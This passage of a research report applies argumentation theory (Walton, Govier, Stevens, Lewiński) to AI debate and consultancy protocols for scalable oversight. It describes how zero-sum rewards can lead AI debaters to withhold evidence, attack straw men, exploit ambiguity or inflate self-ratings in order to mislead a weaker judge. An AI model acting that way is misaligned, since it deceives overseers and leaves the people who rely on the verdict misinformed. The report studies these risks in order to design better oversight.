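In its strict form, an inquiry is cumulative, meaning that once the participants accept a statement, it stays accepted until the inquiry closes. They should therefore assert only what they can firmly establish. Paul could make a claim about his car and drop it when it failed, but an inquirer should not make such a claim so early. Inquirers also may not argue in a circle, because each premise must be better established than the conclusion they draw from it.

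Few real investigations are this strict. Walton describes a system that Black and Hunter designed for medical staff who each hold part of the relevant knowledge, some of it uncertain or inconsistent. Black and Hunter check the system by comparing a dialogue's result with what a single agent would conclude if it held all of both participants' beliefs.

This comparison makes the duty of disclosure fairly exact. If one participant withholds a relevant fact, the two may miss a conclusion that their combined knowledge supports. So in an inquiry, Bob would be at fault for not mentioning late passports. He should also raise any objection he knows of, even against a conclusion he favours, because the participants must consider all the relevant evidence before they finish.

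### Eristic dialogue

Eristic dialogue is named after the Greek word for strife. The participants want to defeat each other, and almost the only rule is that they take turns. One variety is the quarrel, in which people vent a grievance. In another, which Walton and Krabbe call eristic discussion, two people argue to show which is cleverer.

Almost none of the duties of persuasion or inquiry apply in a quarrel. A participant can ignore a challenge, argue in a circle or attack the opponent's character, and does not have to disclose anything. Krabbe and van Laar observe that people in a quarrel still offer perfunctory reasons to look reasonable. An eristic arguer, who argues to win, may also use sound arguments when they offer the best chance of winning. A few good arguments in a transcript therefore do not show that the speakers were trying to settle the question.

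Walton thinks quarrels can do some good because they bring hidden antagonisms into the open. Two copies of a language model presumably have no hidden antagonisms, so a quarrel between them would be only a contest.

### How one type turns into another

Conversations often change type partway through. In an example Walton repeats, two agents deliberate about how to hang a picture and conclude that they need a hammer and a nail. They then negotiate over who will fetch which. The negotiation helps them hang the picture, so Walton describes it as embedded in the deliberation. But when talks between a union and management turn into bitter personal attacks, the quarrel gets in the way of a settlement and may lead to a strike.

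Krabbe and van Laar find three conditions for a legitimate shift in Walton's work. The new dialogue must serve the goals of the old one, the speaker must make the change clear, and the other person must agree to it, at least implicitly. Harmless interruptions are also acceptable if the original dialogue can resume.

Illegitimate shifts can be hard to spot because a move may keep the form of the original dialogue. In the Canadian parliament in 1989, the opposition leader, John Turner, asked why the finance minister did not apply a proposed sales tax to the lies the minister's party had told in the last election, which Turner said would eliminate the deficit overnight. Walton classes this as a shift from debate to quarrel, even though Turner phrased it as a question.

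Walton judges an argument by the rules of the dialogue the participants were originally having. Krabbe and van Laar would let evaluators choose the standard according to what they want to find out. This view suits AI debate better because the debaters never agreed to any particular type of dialogue, so the developer has to decide what the debate is for and judge their conduct by that.

### Aristotle and the testing of claims

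Krabbe and van Laar compare the modern list with four kinds of argument in Aristotle's *Sophistical Refutations*, each of which suggests a kind of discussion. In didactic discussion, a teacher presents a proof from the principles of a subject and the student takes things on trust. Krabbe and van Laar mostly class this as information-seeking. Dialectical discussion starts from generally accepted opinions, and its modern equivalent depends on how it is used. An expert who uses it to convince laypeople is engaged in persuasion, while philosophers who raise difficulties on both sides of a question to find the truth are closer to inquiry. Aristotle's eristic discussion matches the modern type of the same name.

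In peirastic discussion, a layperson tests a supposed expert's claim to knowledge by asking questions and trying to refute the expert using the expert's own answers. Most of Plato's Socratic dialogues contain some peirastic discussion. Its modern counterpart is examination dialogue, whose classification is disputed. Krabbe and van Laar count it as persuasion if someone begins with a view on whether the expert is genuine, and as inquiry if no one does. Walton treats it as a mixture of information-seeking and persuasion.

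The layperson is in much the same position as the judge in scalable oversight, who has to decide whether to trust a system that knows more. In peirastic discussion, questioners can expose some false experts without being experts themselves. But a false expert will pass the test if their answers are consistent with one another and with everything the questioner already knows.

Aristotle also thought that the questioner and the answerer, though opposed, share a task that neither can do well alone. He considered an answerer who refuses to admit the obvious, just to wreck the argument, a bad dialectician, and he allowed the questioner to attack such a speaker instead of the thesis. In his view, an arguer's obligations depend partly on how the opponent behaves.

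### Where the AI protocols fit

Designers of software that argues often choose a dialogue type and then write rules to suit it. *Introduction to the Special Issue* (Macagno and Toniolo, 2022) describes how Walton and Krabbe's list of dialogue types influenced such systems. Irving and colleagues started from complexity theory instead when designing AI debate, so we have to infer its dialogue type from its rules and rewards.

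In his 1993 article, Walton describes debate, which is not one of the six types, as an exchange in which each participant's real goal is to persuade a third party, usually an audience or a referee. The arguments can be persuasive without being very rational, and the rules can be highly permissive, as in a parliament. A good debate comes close to a critical discussion, a model of how two sides can resolve a disagreement by reasoned argument, but Walton adds that many debates are nothing like this model.

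This description fits assigned-side debate well. Paul and Olga's dialogue ended because Paul gave up his claim, whereas a judge can decide a debate while both debaters still stand by their answers. Prakken calls this conflict resolution and compares it to a criminal trial, in which a court can convict a suspect who maintains his innocence. *A Formal Model of Adjudication Dialogues* (Prakken, 2008) formalizes adjudication separately.

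An arguer who wants to persuade an opponent has to pay attention to what the opponent thinks, because the argument needs premises that the opponent accepts. In a debate before a judge, the premises only have to be ones the judge accepts, even if the opponent rejects them. The burden of proof is also weaker in a debate, because an unanswered challenge hurts a debater only if the judge notices it.

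Assigned-side debate is not eristic merely because one side's gain is the other's loss, since Prakken points out that two-person persuasion dialogues are also zero-sum. Persuasion differs from a verbal fight in having rules about how one may win. In assigned-side debate, it is mostly the judge who must enforce these rules, and a debater that wins by a trick gets the same reward as one that wins by a sound argument. Training can therefore push debaters towards eristic dialogue wherever tricks work on the judge.

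The classification in the following table is this report's own. It applies Walton and Krabbe's categories, and Walton's account of debate, to each protocol's rules and rewards.

| Protocol | Nearest dialogue type | Obligations it predicts | Likely shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned-side debate | Debate, or persuasion aimed at a third party | Keep to the assigned answer and support claims that the opponent challenges; no duty to disclose evidence for the other side | Towards eristic dialogue, since only victory earns a reward |
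| Proposer-critic debate | Examination, or the testing of a claim | The proposer gives reasons for its answer; the critic gives reasons for its objections and concedes what it cannot fault | Towards debate, if the critic gains only when the proposer loses |
| Consultancy | Information-seeking in form, but persuasion if the consultant has an assigned answer | Answer the judge's questions; a consultant that is informing must also disclose what counts against its answer | From informing the judge to persuading the judge, perhaps unannounced |

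Proposer-critic debate resembles an examination because the critic does not have to defend a rival answer. How long the critic stays open-minded depends on how it is rewarded. If it gains only what the proposer loses, as in the 2026 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, it has an incentive to attack correct answers, and the examination turns into a debate. This incentive is weaker when both models can win by agreeing, but the critic might then agree too readily.

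The permitted moves also matter. *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation* (Prakken, 2005) presents a framework in which every reply either attacks an earlier move or surrenders to it. Prakken suggests that this structure may be less suitable for investigating a question than for settling a dispute. For example, a critic would have no obvious way to add a better reason for the proposer's answer.

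A consultant with an assigned answer is trying to persuade the judge, even though consultancy looks like information-seeking because the consultant has information the judge lacks. If the judge takes the consultant's statements for neutral information, the shift to persuasion fails two of the conditions Krabbe and van Laar list, because nobody announced it and the judge did not agree to it. The developer can avoid this by telling the judge that the consultant may be defending a wrong answer. The judge can then question the consultant as Aristotle's layperson questions a supposed expert. Open consultancy is closer to ordinary information-seeking because nobody assigns the answer.

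### Obligations and actual conduct

A dialogue type describes how an arguer ought to behave, but a trained model tends to behave in whatever way its training rewarded. Prakken separates how arguers should behave from how they do behave by leaving strategy out of his definition of a dialogue system. Assigned-side debate is a kind of persuasion, which obliges debaters to defend their claims when challenged, but they won't necessarily do so.

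Human conversations fit the types only loosely. Walton cites a study by Lamiani and colleagues of 30 consultations between doctors and haemophilia patients. The researchers found at least one deliberation in 80 per cent of the consultations, but a single consultation could contain several, and some had no proper opening or closing stage. According to Krabbe and van Laar, political debates mix eristic dialogue with persuasion and deliberation, so a remark may be legitimate as part of one type but not another.

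AI protocols can also mix types of dialogue. In the 2023 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the debaters are rivals, as in persuasion, but Alice must write down every step of her procedure before Bob attacks one of them. This full record is closer to what an inquiry requires.

The classification in the table remains untested. In a related study, *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026), 13 students and nine systems built on language models held 192 debates on British politics under rules adapted from Prakken's. Each debater had to argue from an assigned left-wing or right-wing viewpoint, and would lose if it withdrew its opening claim or conceded the opponent's. Separately, 3,234 crowdworkers compared excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker.

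The two measures gave different rankings. The crowdworkers' choices put the nine AI systems in the top nine places. Under the formal rules, a student came first and the AI systems placed between second and fourteenth, though on average they still ranked above the students. This fits Walton's view that an arguer can impress an audience without doing equally well in a critical discussion.

However, the formal ranking is a doubtful measure of good argument because each AI system judged for itself whether it had made a losing concession. A system that never admitted defeat could therefore do no worse than a draw. The systems also used older models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium), and all the debates were on one topic.

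Robinson and colleagues used the same rules throughout, so their results cannot show whether the protocol affects how debaters treat each other. To find out, researchers could give the same models the same questions under assigned-side debate, proposer-critic debate and consultancy. They could then count how often the models leave challenges unanswered, stand by claims an opponent has refuted, or withhold evidence they would disclose if asked.

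## How much charity opponents owe each other

The rules of persuasion dialogue do not specify how hard Bob must try to understand Alice before he replies. Some argumentation theorists think opponents owe each other a generous reading, while others think they need only avoid an absurd one. These theorists were writing about people, so whether two AI systems owe each other any such duty is a separate question.

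### Fairness, prudence and truth

The classic account of charity in argument comes from Michael Scriven's textbook *Reasoning* (1976). In a passage that Govier quotes at length, Scriven tells critics to look for the best interpretation of an argument instead of the worst. They may reword it slightly to say what a sensible person would more likely have meant, but he doesn't want them to excuse every error. He thinks it is unfair to exploit a slip of the tongue or make much of a minor point badly put, and also unwise, because the opponent can easily repair the wording and the critic then has to start again. For example, if Bob refutes Alice's claim that no passport ever arrives within a month, Alice need only answer that she meant the ordinary service.

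Prudence gives a debater a reason to be charitable only when the opponent will repair the argument. Stevens points out that this reason disappears when the opponent is unlikely to notice that a better reading was available. Govier adds that a critic who wants to win over an audience while the arguer is absent may do best to choose an unsympathetic reading and dismiss it quickly. When debaters take turns, the last speaker is in nearly the same position because the opponent cannot reply.

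The philosopher Jonathan Adler defended charity on epistemic grounds, because it helps people find the truth. An argument that fails even in its strongest form probably has a flaw in its reasoning and not just in its wording. Govier objected that a critic who changes the premises learns only whether the conclusion holds given the new premises, not whether the original argument was good. She added that people who cared only about whether the conclusion was true would gather everything they knew about it and have little reason to interpret anyone. In a preface to the reissued chapter, she says she should have given epistemic reasons more attention.

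### Govier's moderate charity

Charity comes in degrees. Govier borrows a five-rule scale from Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett that runs from the weakest rule, not to assume in advance that people are irrational, to the strongest, never to interpret them as irrational. She accepts the scale up to its middle rule, which allows a critic to find someone irrational only with good evidence about what they were doing, and calls this moderate charity. Any stronger rule overrides the evidence of what the person said.

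Suppose someone writes to a newspaper that Calgary is an unfriendly city because the people at the zoo were unfriendly to him. A strongly charitable reader would look for a better argument behind the letter. A moderately charitable one would accept that he reasoned hastily, since the word "because" shows what his reason was. Moderate charity helps when the evidence leaves room for doubt. The president of Atomic Energy of Canada once said that radioactive waste could be stored safely deep underground. He could have meant that storage carried no risk, or only a small and acceptable one. Govier would choose the second reading, which is easier to defend and fits his words equally well.

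She objects to strong charity mainly because interpreters judge what is sensible by their own standards, so the improved argument tends to be one they would have given themselves. "With too much charity we will seek understanding of others to find only ourselves," she writes. Bob might turn Alice's worry about passports into a worry about cost, because cost would persuade him, and then answer an argument that nobody had made.

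Govier derives moderate charity from the purpose of arguing rather than from ethics, by analogy with H. P. Grice's account of conversation as a cooperative activity. People who appear to be arguing are normally trying to give good reasons for claims they believe, so listeners should presume this until they have evidence against it. Listeners don't owe even moderate charity to a twenty-second television advertisement, because its makers are not trying to persuade with reasons.

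Ethics can even count against charity, if a critic also has duties to an audience. Govier discusses a newspaper columnist who declared in 1984 that nuclear weapons "will not disappear". He could have meant that they would never disappear, or only that they would remain for the next ten or twenty years. His readers, perhaps 100,000 of them, might accept the weaker claim and come to believe the stronger one without noticing the difference. Govier says a critic with a substantial audience should point out the ambiguity rather than quietly choose the more charitable reading.

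### Lewiński's contest

Lewiński, in *The Paradox of Charity* (2012), doubts that opponents should have to be charitable at all. He regards an argument as a contest that benefits both sides, because they find out whether a claim holds up by attacking and defending it as well as they can. If one side goes easy on the other, a bad claim may survive, so each side should answer for its own case. Someone who defends a claim well and still loses has helped show that the claim was at fault.

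Lewiński therefore permits what he calls the strategy of the easiest objection, in which a critic first attacks whatever looks easiest to refute. He compares this to a chess player who targets the weakest point in the opponent's position. The comparison holds only if the whole argument depends on that point. Otherwise, a critic who claims complete victory commits the weak man fallacy.

The strategy has a limit, because opponents owe each other a plausible reading, though not the most favourable one. Lewiński illustrates this with two students discussing a sold-out concert. One says the weekend wasn't bad, because "some of us" managed to get a ticket. In ordinary speech, "some" suggests three or more people but not the whole group, while in logic one person is enough. If only the speaker got a ticket, his friend may hold him to the ordinary meaning and object that his claim was false. She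 need not choose the logical meaning just because it would make the claim true. But she may not take "some" to mean "most", because in most ordinary contexts nobody would understand it that way.

An observer who has to decide between the two students cannot be charitable to one without being uncharitable to the other, which Lewiński calls the paradox of charity. If the observer accepts the logical meaning, the speaker was right and his friend attacked a straw man. If the observer accepts the ordinary meaning, her objection succeeds.

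The same thing can happen to the judge of a debate. Suppose Bob says that an expedited passport can arrive in two weeks, and Alice objects that many take longer. Her objection refutes him if he meant that a traveller can rely on two weeks, but it misses his point if he meant only that some passports arrive that soon.

Lewiński would use charity only as a last resort. The observer should first look for an unambiguous reading, and then for one that both sides accept or that would be fair to both. If doubt remains, who gets the benefit of it should depend on the setting. It should go to the student defending a claim in a classroom, but to the critic in a criminal trial or an academic review, where accepting a false claim would be harmful. Lewiński has little sympathy for vague speakers, because vagueness lets them suggest something bold and retreat to something modest under pressure.

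AI debate is closer to the trial than to the classroom because it exists to test claims that the judge cannot check alone. So if Bob won't say how reliable the expedited service is, the traveller should assume that his argument depends on the service being reliable and hold him to that. This extends Lewiński's rule, which gives one side the benefit of the doubt for the whole discussion. In assigned-side debate, both debaters defend an answer, so the judge would have to apply the rule to each unclear statement separately, against whichever debater relies on it.

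### When charity itself distorts

Aikin and Casey use the term "iron man" for the opposite of a straw man. Steelmanning becomes iron-manning when the interpreter presents the improved argument as the arguer's own.

Stevens argues in *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation* that an iron man does harm in several ways, even though it favours the arguer. The arguer never learns what was wrong with the original argument, and everyone else loses the chance to examine it. The arguer may also gain credibility they didn't earn. If they dislike the new version, they will find it awkward to object, because the interpreter seemed to be trying to help.

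A demand for charity can also silence a critic. Stevens cites work by C. A. Lockard on arguers who answer an objection by calling it uncharitable, which spares them from showing why it fails. The critic must then work out how the argument could survive, or look stupid or mean. Lockard finds that in philosophy people make this demand more often of minority critics of mainstream views than the other way round. A debater could use the same tactic to win whenever the judge cannot tell a real misreading from a fair objection.

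### Stevens's moral case

Stevens defends more charity than Govier does, and on moral grounds. Govier asks Bob to presume that Alice is trying to give good reasons, while Stevens asks him to presume that she has some, at least given her own view of the world. Stevens gives three reasons why asking Alice what she meant won't always be enough. Alice may need Bob's help to state her point better, Bob may not notice that she could be read another way, or the setting may prevent him from asking, as when people argue on Twitter.

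Stevens's first argument is that it humiliates people to start an argument with them and then refuse to make the effort needed to understand them. Respecting people includes respecting them as beings who can have reasons and understand the reasons of others. Nobody has to argue with everyone, but someone who freely starts an argument at least appears to offer a fair exchange of reasons, and the other person responds by treating them as a reasonable equal. If they then refuse to make the effort, the offer was a pretence, and they have accepted respect without returning it, as though only their own reasons mattered. A person's dignity doesn't depend on their skill with words, so a clumsy speaker has the same claim to be understood as a fluent one. Stevens makes an exception for people who are careless on purpose, such as internet trolls.

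The argument is most convincing about people who know they should try harder and refuse, and less so about someone who sincerely accepts the first reading that comes to mind. Stevens herself says a person can do this while taking part in good faith. Such a person may be at fault for not trying harder, but it is hard to call them a deceiver.

She offers readers who reject appeals to dignity an argument from harm instead. Citing psychological research by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, she says people feel valued when others invite them to argue and sincerely try to understand them. It can hurt them to discover that the invitation was insincere. People may also need a voice in a decision so that it takes account of their interests. Letting them speak without trying to understand them is then like letting them vote without counting their votes.

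Stevens concludes that charity is a *pro tanto* duty, one that always carries some weight but can be outweighed by other duties. She accepts Govier's warning about strong charity, because having one's reasons replaced by somebody else's is also humiliating. Bob should therefore look for the reason Alice's argument offers from her point of view, suggest possible readings and let her correct them.

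In her later paper, Stevens recommends what she calls complex charity, in which the interpreter first works out Alice's reason and then seriously considers whether it is a good one. She borrows an example in which you have angered a poisonous snake and believe that running away will save you, although this snake attacks moving targets. An interpreter who sees why you want to run but doesn't ask whether you should has understood you, but is treating you as an object of study.

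### What makes a contest acceptable

According to Stevens, how much effort charity requires depends on the type of dialogue. Lewiński's contest is an example of what the philosopher Daniel Cohen calls the dominant adversarial model of argument. In this model, each arguer tries to win by defending their own claim and attacking the other's, and the rivalry is supposed to weed out bad arguments. Stevens largely agrees with Lewiński about contests that work this way. Attacking Alice's argument doesn't humiliate her if her reasons get their proper weight in the contest. Opponents then owe each other only enough effort to avoid implausible readings.

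Even avoiding a straw man can take a lot of effort. It differs from being charitable only in degree, because both require trying to understand what the other person meant. People from different backgrounds may disagree about which readings are plausible. And people who badly want to win are more inclined to see the other side's arguments as weak.

Stevens says that a contest is acceptable only if the arguers care somewhat more about learning the truth than about winning. Otherwise they won't acknowledge good points or resist dishonest tactics. They must also be roughly equal in their ability to make and assess arguments, and in how clearly they understand their own reasons. Without this equality, the contest tests the arguers' wits rather than their reasons. Social expectations can also put someone at a disadvantage, for example if politeness requires them to defer to a senior opponent. When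 these conditions aren't met, arguers can no longer use the contest as an excuse for making little effort.

Cooperative dialogues require more charity. In a deliberation, participants try to collect every relevant reason, and refusing to interpret someone's contribution charitably implies that it could not have been worth having. Stevens also describes a contest in which the arguers pause whenever one of them has trouble expressing a reason, work together to formulate it, and then go back to arguing against each other. This is especially demanding because each arguer must keep checking whether they have understood the other.

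Bob cannot escape these demands just by declaring that he wants a contest. Stevens holds that arguers must help choose a suitable type of dialogue and then make the effort it requires. The reasons for charity usually favour a cooperative type, but other reasons can outweigh them. For instance, a plausible victim of discrimination should not have to deliberate with the alleged perpetrators, because that could mean helping them develop arguments that assume the victim's inferiority.

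The more power someone has to decide how friendly or aggressive a discussion will be, the more responsibility they bear for that choice. If a professor aggressively attacks a doctoral student's talk, the student may be afraid to suggest a friendlier discussion, in which case the professor has in effect chosen for both of them.

### Whether the duties apply to AI debaters

Stevens developed this account for people, and in a note in her later paper she sets aside arguments offered by AI. Applying the account to AI debate is therefore an inference, and requires changing several parts of it.

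Two copies of one model are more equal in skill than any two people, so developers can meet Stevens's condition of equal ability almost perfectly in self-play. This also weakens one of Stevens's reasons for charity, because if Alice and Bob are the same model, Alice can usually express her reasons as well as Bob could. But Bob may still not notice that Alice's argument can be read another way, and if speeches are simultaneous or rounds are few, he may have no chance to ask what she meant.

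Stevens wanted arguers to be equal so that they would have a contest of reasons, and in her contests they assess each other's arguments. Equality between the debaters does not guarantee such a contest in AI debate, because the arguments are assessed by a judge who is weaker than both of them. A misreading that Alice spots at once may still convince the judge. The inequality that matters here is between the debaters and the judge, and the designer cannot simply remove it, because it is the reason for using debate.

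The basic protocol rewards debaters only for winning the verdict, so nothing in it makes them care more about truth than about winning. Irving and colleagues hope that competition can substitute for that motive. Stevens considers a similar reply about human contests and doubts that opponents will reliably catch every fallacy. Whether AI debaters would is a question for experiments. But caring more about truth than about winning still matters if we set aside her moral arguments, because she thinks a contest needs it to produce knowledge as well as to be fair.

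Her moral arguments are harder to apply to AI debate. Bob can humiliate Alice only if she has dignity, and he can hurt her only if she has feelings. These arguments might apply if AI systems turned out to have either, but the case for charity in AI debate shouldn't depend on that. The argument about having a voice can be adapted by considering the traveller's interest in where she goes, since Alice has none. If Bob misrepresents a good argument and the judge ignores it, the traveller may end up on the wrong holiday. Bob would then owe it to the traveller to treat Alice's argument properly. It is unclear whether an AI system can have duties, but the designer still has a reason to train Bob to meet this standard.

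Govier's case for moderate charity also fits assigned-side debate poorly, because it presumes that arguers believe what they are arguing for, and at least some assigned debaters don't. Stevens's principle has a similar problem, since Alice may not really think Alaska is best from any point of view. So Bob has no particular reason to presume that her case is good. He still has a reason to report it accurately, because a judge who relies on a distorted version may reach the wrong verdict. Presuming sincerity is more reasonable in proposer-critic debate, though the proposer may still argue for whatever it expects the judge to accept.

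Adler's epistemic argument applies better to AI debate. The traveller wants to know where to go, not how well Alice argued, so Govier's objection that testing an improved argument tells us little about the original matters less here. Stevens cites Evert Vedung for the similar point that charity makes most sense when the aim is to assess a position rather than a particular arguer.

In training, however, the verdict also decides what Alice learns. Suppose her argument for Alaska is faulty, but the judge applies strong charity, repairs the argument and declares her the winner. The verdict may be right, but the training will make Alice more likely to use the faulty argument again. It would be safer for the judge to assess the argument Alice gave, and for anyone who improves it to say clearly that the improvement is their own.

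Govier's example of the newspaper columnist suggests that if Bob cannot tell whether Alice means that passports are usually late or always late, he should tell the judge that both readings are possible and say which one his objection answers. This is compatible with Lewiński's view, because Bob doesn't have to strengthen Alice's case. It also stops him from winning through an ambiguity the judge failed to notice.

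The judge should be more cautious about charity than the debaters. Stevens warns that trying to see the world as another person sees it can be dangerous if that person argues more skilfully than you and wants to manipulate you. Her example is the American radical right's practice of "red-pilling", which immerses recruits in a worldview until it replaces their own. A judge weaker than both debaters faces a similar risk. Telling it to read both sides as generously as possible could make it easier to mislead, but asking the debaters to clarify their statements would not require it to adopt anyone's point of view.

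Finally, AI debaters have little say in the type of dialogue. Bob can suggest to Alice that they work together, but the reward stays zero-sum. Stevens says in a note that individual arguers lose some of their responsibility when an authority fixes the type in advance, but that someone may still be responsible for the harm that type causes. She doesn't say who. Since she ties responsibility to the power to choose, the natural candidate is the designer of the protocol, who chooses the reward, the number of speeches and the judge's instructions.

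The designer also strongly affects how well the debaters meet the demands of that type, because training shapes how carefully they read each other. Lewiński could reasonably tell two people that each is responsible for defending their own case. A designer cannot rely on this answer if the judge cannot recognise a straw man, or if the rules give Alice no chance to correct one.

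## The view that oversight should be a joint inquiry

If the designer is responsible for the type of dialogue the debaters have, the designer could choose not to set up a contest. One reason to avoid a contest is that it encourages debaters to hide evidence. Bob gains by keeping quiet about late passports, but the traveller needs that fact more than she needs to know who argues better. If both systems gained only when she decided well, neither would have a reason to withhold evidence or set up a straw man.

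Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, propose modelling conversations between people and AI systems as inquiries, in which the participants pool what they know to settle a question. Their concern is value alignment, or making AI decisions fit human preferences and values. They don't discuss AI debate, but they reject persuasion dialogue for joint reasoning because it is zero-sum, and AI debate relies on being zero-sum too.

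In one of their examples, an assistant offers a user a week in Dubai or a week in Miami, both within her budget. She prefers Miami, and when the assistant asks why, she says that according to Amnesty International, Dubai has unethical labour practices. The assistant plans the Miami trip and can take her concern into account next time. The decision needed both the assistant's knowledge of the resorts and the user's knowledge of what she cared about.

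A cooperative assistant can still criticize a user's reasoning. In another example, a user argues from the principle that all humans have a right to life. If she also supports the death penalty, the assistant can point out the contradiction, and she might then narrow her principle. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues want the assistant to explore the reasons with her without trying to persuade her of a particular view.

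### How inquiry differs from persuasion in the formal models

In the formal models, each participant's beliefs consist of facts and rules of inference. An argument links some of these beliefs to a conclusion. Two arguments attack each other if their conclusions contradict, and an attack succeeds unless the argument under attack is preferable, for instance because it appeals to a more important value. Roughly, an argument is justified if the available beliefs can defend it against every successful attack. New information can overturn a justified argument.

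In a persuasion dialogue, each participant builds their own arguments. In an inquiry, one participant can supply a premise and another the rule that makes it relevant, leading to a conclusion neither could have reached alone. Persuasion systems also don't let participants attack their own arguments. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues think an inquiry should allow this, because its aim is to find the truth.

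Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues judge an inquiry by whether it is sound and complete. It is sound if every claim it establishes is the conclusion of a justified argument, and complete if it establishes every claim put forward in the dialogue that has such an argument. They allow both to be judged against either the beliefs that participants state or all the beliefs they hold between them. If only stated beliefs count, a dialogue can be sound even though a participant hid a fact that would have changed its result. Only the stronger standard, which counts all their beliefs, captures the advantage that inquiry is supposed to have. Even then, the conclusion may be false if the participants share a false belief.

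The proposal is mostly a plan for research. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues found few formal inquiry systems that meet their standard, the main exception being Black and Hunter's. In preliminary tests by Bezou-Vrakatseli's group, language models could name the pattern of reasoning in an argument but confused similar patterns.

It is also unclear how to get an AI system to attack its own arguments. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes one method. Each agent rates the strength of its claims from 0 to 1, and its position's score is the average strength multiplied by *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of claims. An agent with claims rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 scores 0.525. If it drops the weakest claim, its score rises to 0.6, and its instructions state how much it would gain. But an agent can also raise its score by overrating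 its claims, so this method of encouraging self-criticism still depends on opponents to bring inflated ratings down through cross-examination.

### One question argued both ways

Suppose the question is whether the traveller can count on reaching Bali next month. Alice and Bob each know some of the relevant facts.

In a persuasion dialogue, Alice argues that she can't and Bob argues that she can. Alice says an ordinary passport takes more than a month. Bob replies that an expedited one takes about two weeks. Alice could ask whether it ever takes longer, and Bob would have to defend his claim or withdraw it. If she doesn't think to ask, she has nothing left to say and Bob wins.

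An inquiry might begin with the same two statements. Bob then attacks his own argument by adding that some expedited passports arrive late, so for the moment the answer is no. Alice says that the passport office in Seattle gives emergency appointments to people who are about to fly, and Bob knows that the traveller lives in Seattle. They combine these two facts into an argument that she can get a passport even if the expedited one is late, and the answer becomes yes.

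| Fact | Who knows it | Persuasion | Inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary passports take more than a month | Alice | Stated | Stated |
| Expedited passports usually take two weeks | Bob | Stated | Stated |
| Some expedited passports are late | Bob | Withheld | Stated |
| The Seattle office gives emergency appointments | Alice | Withheld | Stated |
| The traveller lives in Seattle | Bob | Never comes up | Stated |

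Both dialogues end with yes, but only the inquiry covers what the traveller should do if her passport is late. If she lived far from any such office, the inquiry would end with no, while the persuasion dialogue would still end with yes and she might miss her trip.

The example favours inquiry because Alice and Bob know different things. In self-play, Alice would also know that expedited passports can be late and would say so. A contest between copies can therefore bring out many of the facts that an inquiry would, if it lasts long enough, but it is still likely to omit facts that help neither side. If Alice must defend Alaska and Bob must defend Bali, neither gains by mentioning that Hawaii is warm and that an American needs no passport to go there.

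### Whether arguers have to be opponents

Philosophers disagree about whether arguing, by its nature, makes people opponents. Casey (2020), in *Adversariality and Argumentation*, surveys their objections to adversarial argument. Some critics think that using the language of war, such as talk of attacking positions, leads people to behave aggressively, and that other metaphors, such as barn-raising, would help. Others, such as Janice Moulton, accept that some kinds of argument are contests but object that philosophers treat the contest as the standard method.

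Govier thinks that argument is adversarial in a minimal sense, because anyone who holds a belief must think that people who deny it are wrong, and is to that extent their opponent, however politely they talk. Phyllis Rooney replies that disagreeing doesn't make people opponents, because both want the truth. Sharon Bailin and Mark Battersby agree with her, and say in a passage Casey quotes that arguers who are willing to follow the reasoning where it leads are "involved in a joint endeavour".

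Casey distinguishes competing for something that only one side can have from trying to impose a result on someone. People don't have to compete for the truth, since one person can have it without depriving another, but debaters have to compete for their reward because the designer made it zero-sum. Rooney's point therefore suggests that the rivalry between AI debaters comes from the reward and that a designer could remove it, though it doesn't make them partners.

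Casey himself argues that even friendly argument is adversarial, because people can't choose their beliefs. Nobody can decide to believe that 5 + 4 = 11, even if someone offers them an ice cream. A good argument changes a person's belief whether or not they want it changed. Propagandists can also exploit people who already agree with them, by giving them more reasons for what they think. This definition is so broad that it makes most teaching adversarial, which limits its use in choosing a protocol. However, it applies to the judge, whose beliefs two cooperating systems can manipulate as easily as two rivals can.

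Bailin and Battersby think the purpose of argument is to improve what the arguers know. They conclude that arguers should share every task, including finding reasons on both sides, raising objections and revising the conclusion. In *The Attraction of the Ideal has no Traction on the Real*, Stevens and Cohen (2018) accept this purpose for the sake of argument but reject the conclusion. In one example, a couple argue about who should walk the dog on a cold, wet night. A fully cooperative arguer would remind her partner that he chased the raccoon away from the garbage last night, even though this would lose her the argument. Stevens and Cohen doubt that she must always help him this way.

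They argue that an arguer who cares about the truth may sometimes serve it better by trying to win. Citing the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, they say that people judge others' arguments with less bias than their own, so a group with committed opponents may reason better than one without. This works only if the opponents also care enough about the truth to admit defeat. The setting can matter too, since a defence lawyer who helps the prosecution in a criminal trial fails a client who has a right to a committed defender. If one person argues for a side while everyone else stays neutral, that side gets too much of the discussion.

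For such cases Stevens and Cohen recommend roles, such as proponent, opponent and judge. Assigning roles ensures that somebody does each necessary task, and lets arguers who don't trust one another leave the verdict to a third party. AI debate has a similar structure. But Stevens and Cohen warn that people who take the role of opponent may pick up aggressive habits. They advise arguers to prefer the least adversarial role that suits the situation, and to become more cooperative as trust grows.

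The point about bias rests on human psychology, though something similar may be true of language models. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites 2024 work by Kamoi and colleagues, who found no reliable evidence that models can correct themselves on general tasks using only their own feedback. If newer models still have this weakness, allowing a model to attack its own arguments won't be enough, and an inquiry will need a separate critic.

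### What people do when told to agree

Felton and Crowell (2022), in *Argumentation as a Collaborative Enterprise*, tested how the goal of an argument affects the way people argue. They recruited 162 first-year college students, 78 law students and 74 doctoral students in science. They paired each person with someone from the same group who held the opposite view on capital punishment, which gave 157 pairs. They randomly assigned some pairs to reach consensus and the others to persuade their partner. The pairs then argued in an online chat to prepare for writing an essay. Felton and Crowell classified the remarks by purpose, without knowing which instructions a pair had received.

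Pairs who sought consensus more often reviewed their progress and accepted or qualified each other's positions. This is unsurprising, since the instructions asked for something close to that. The goal had a clearer effect on the first-year students. Those told to persuade made more new claims than any other group, often instead of answering their partner. Felton and Crowell compare these students' exchanges to a quarrel.

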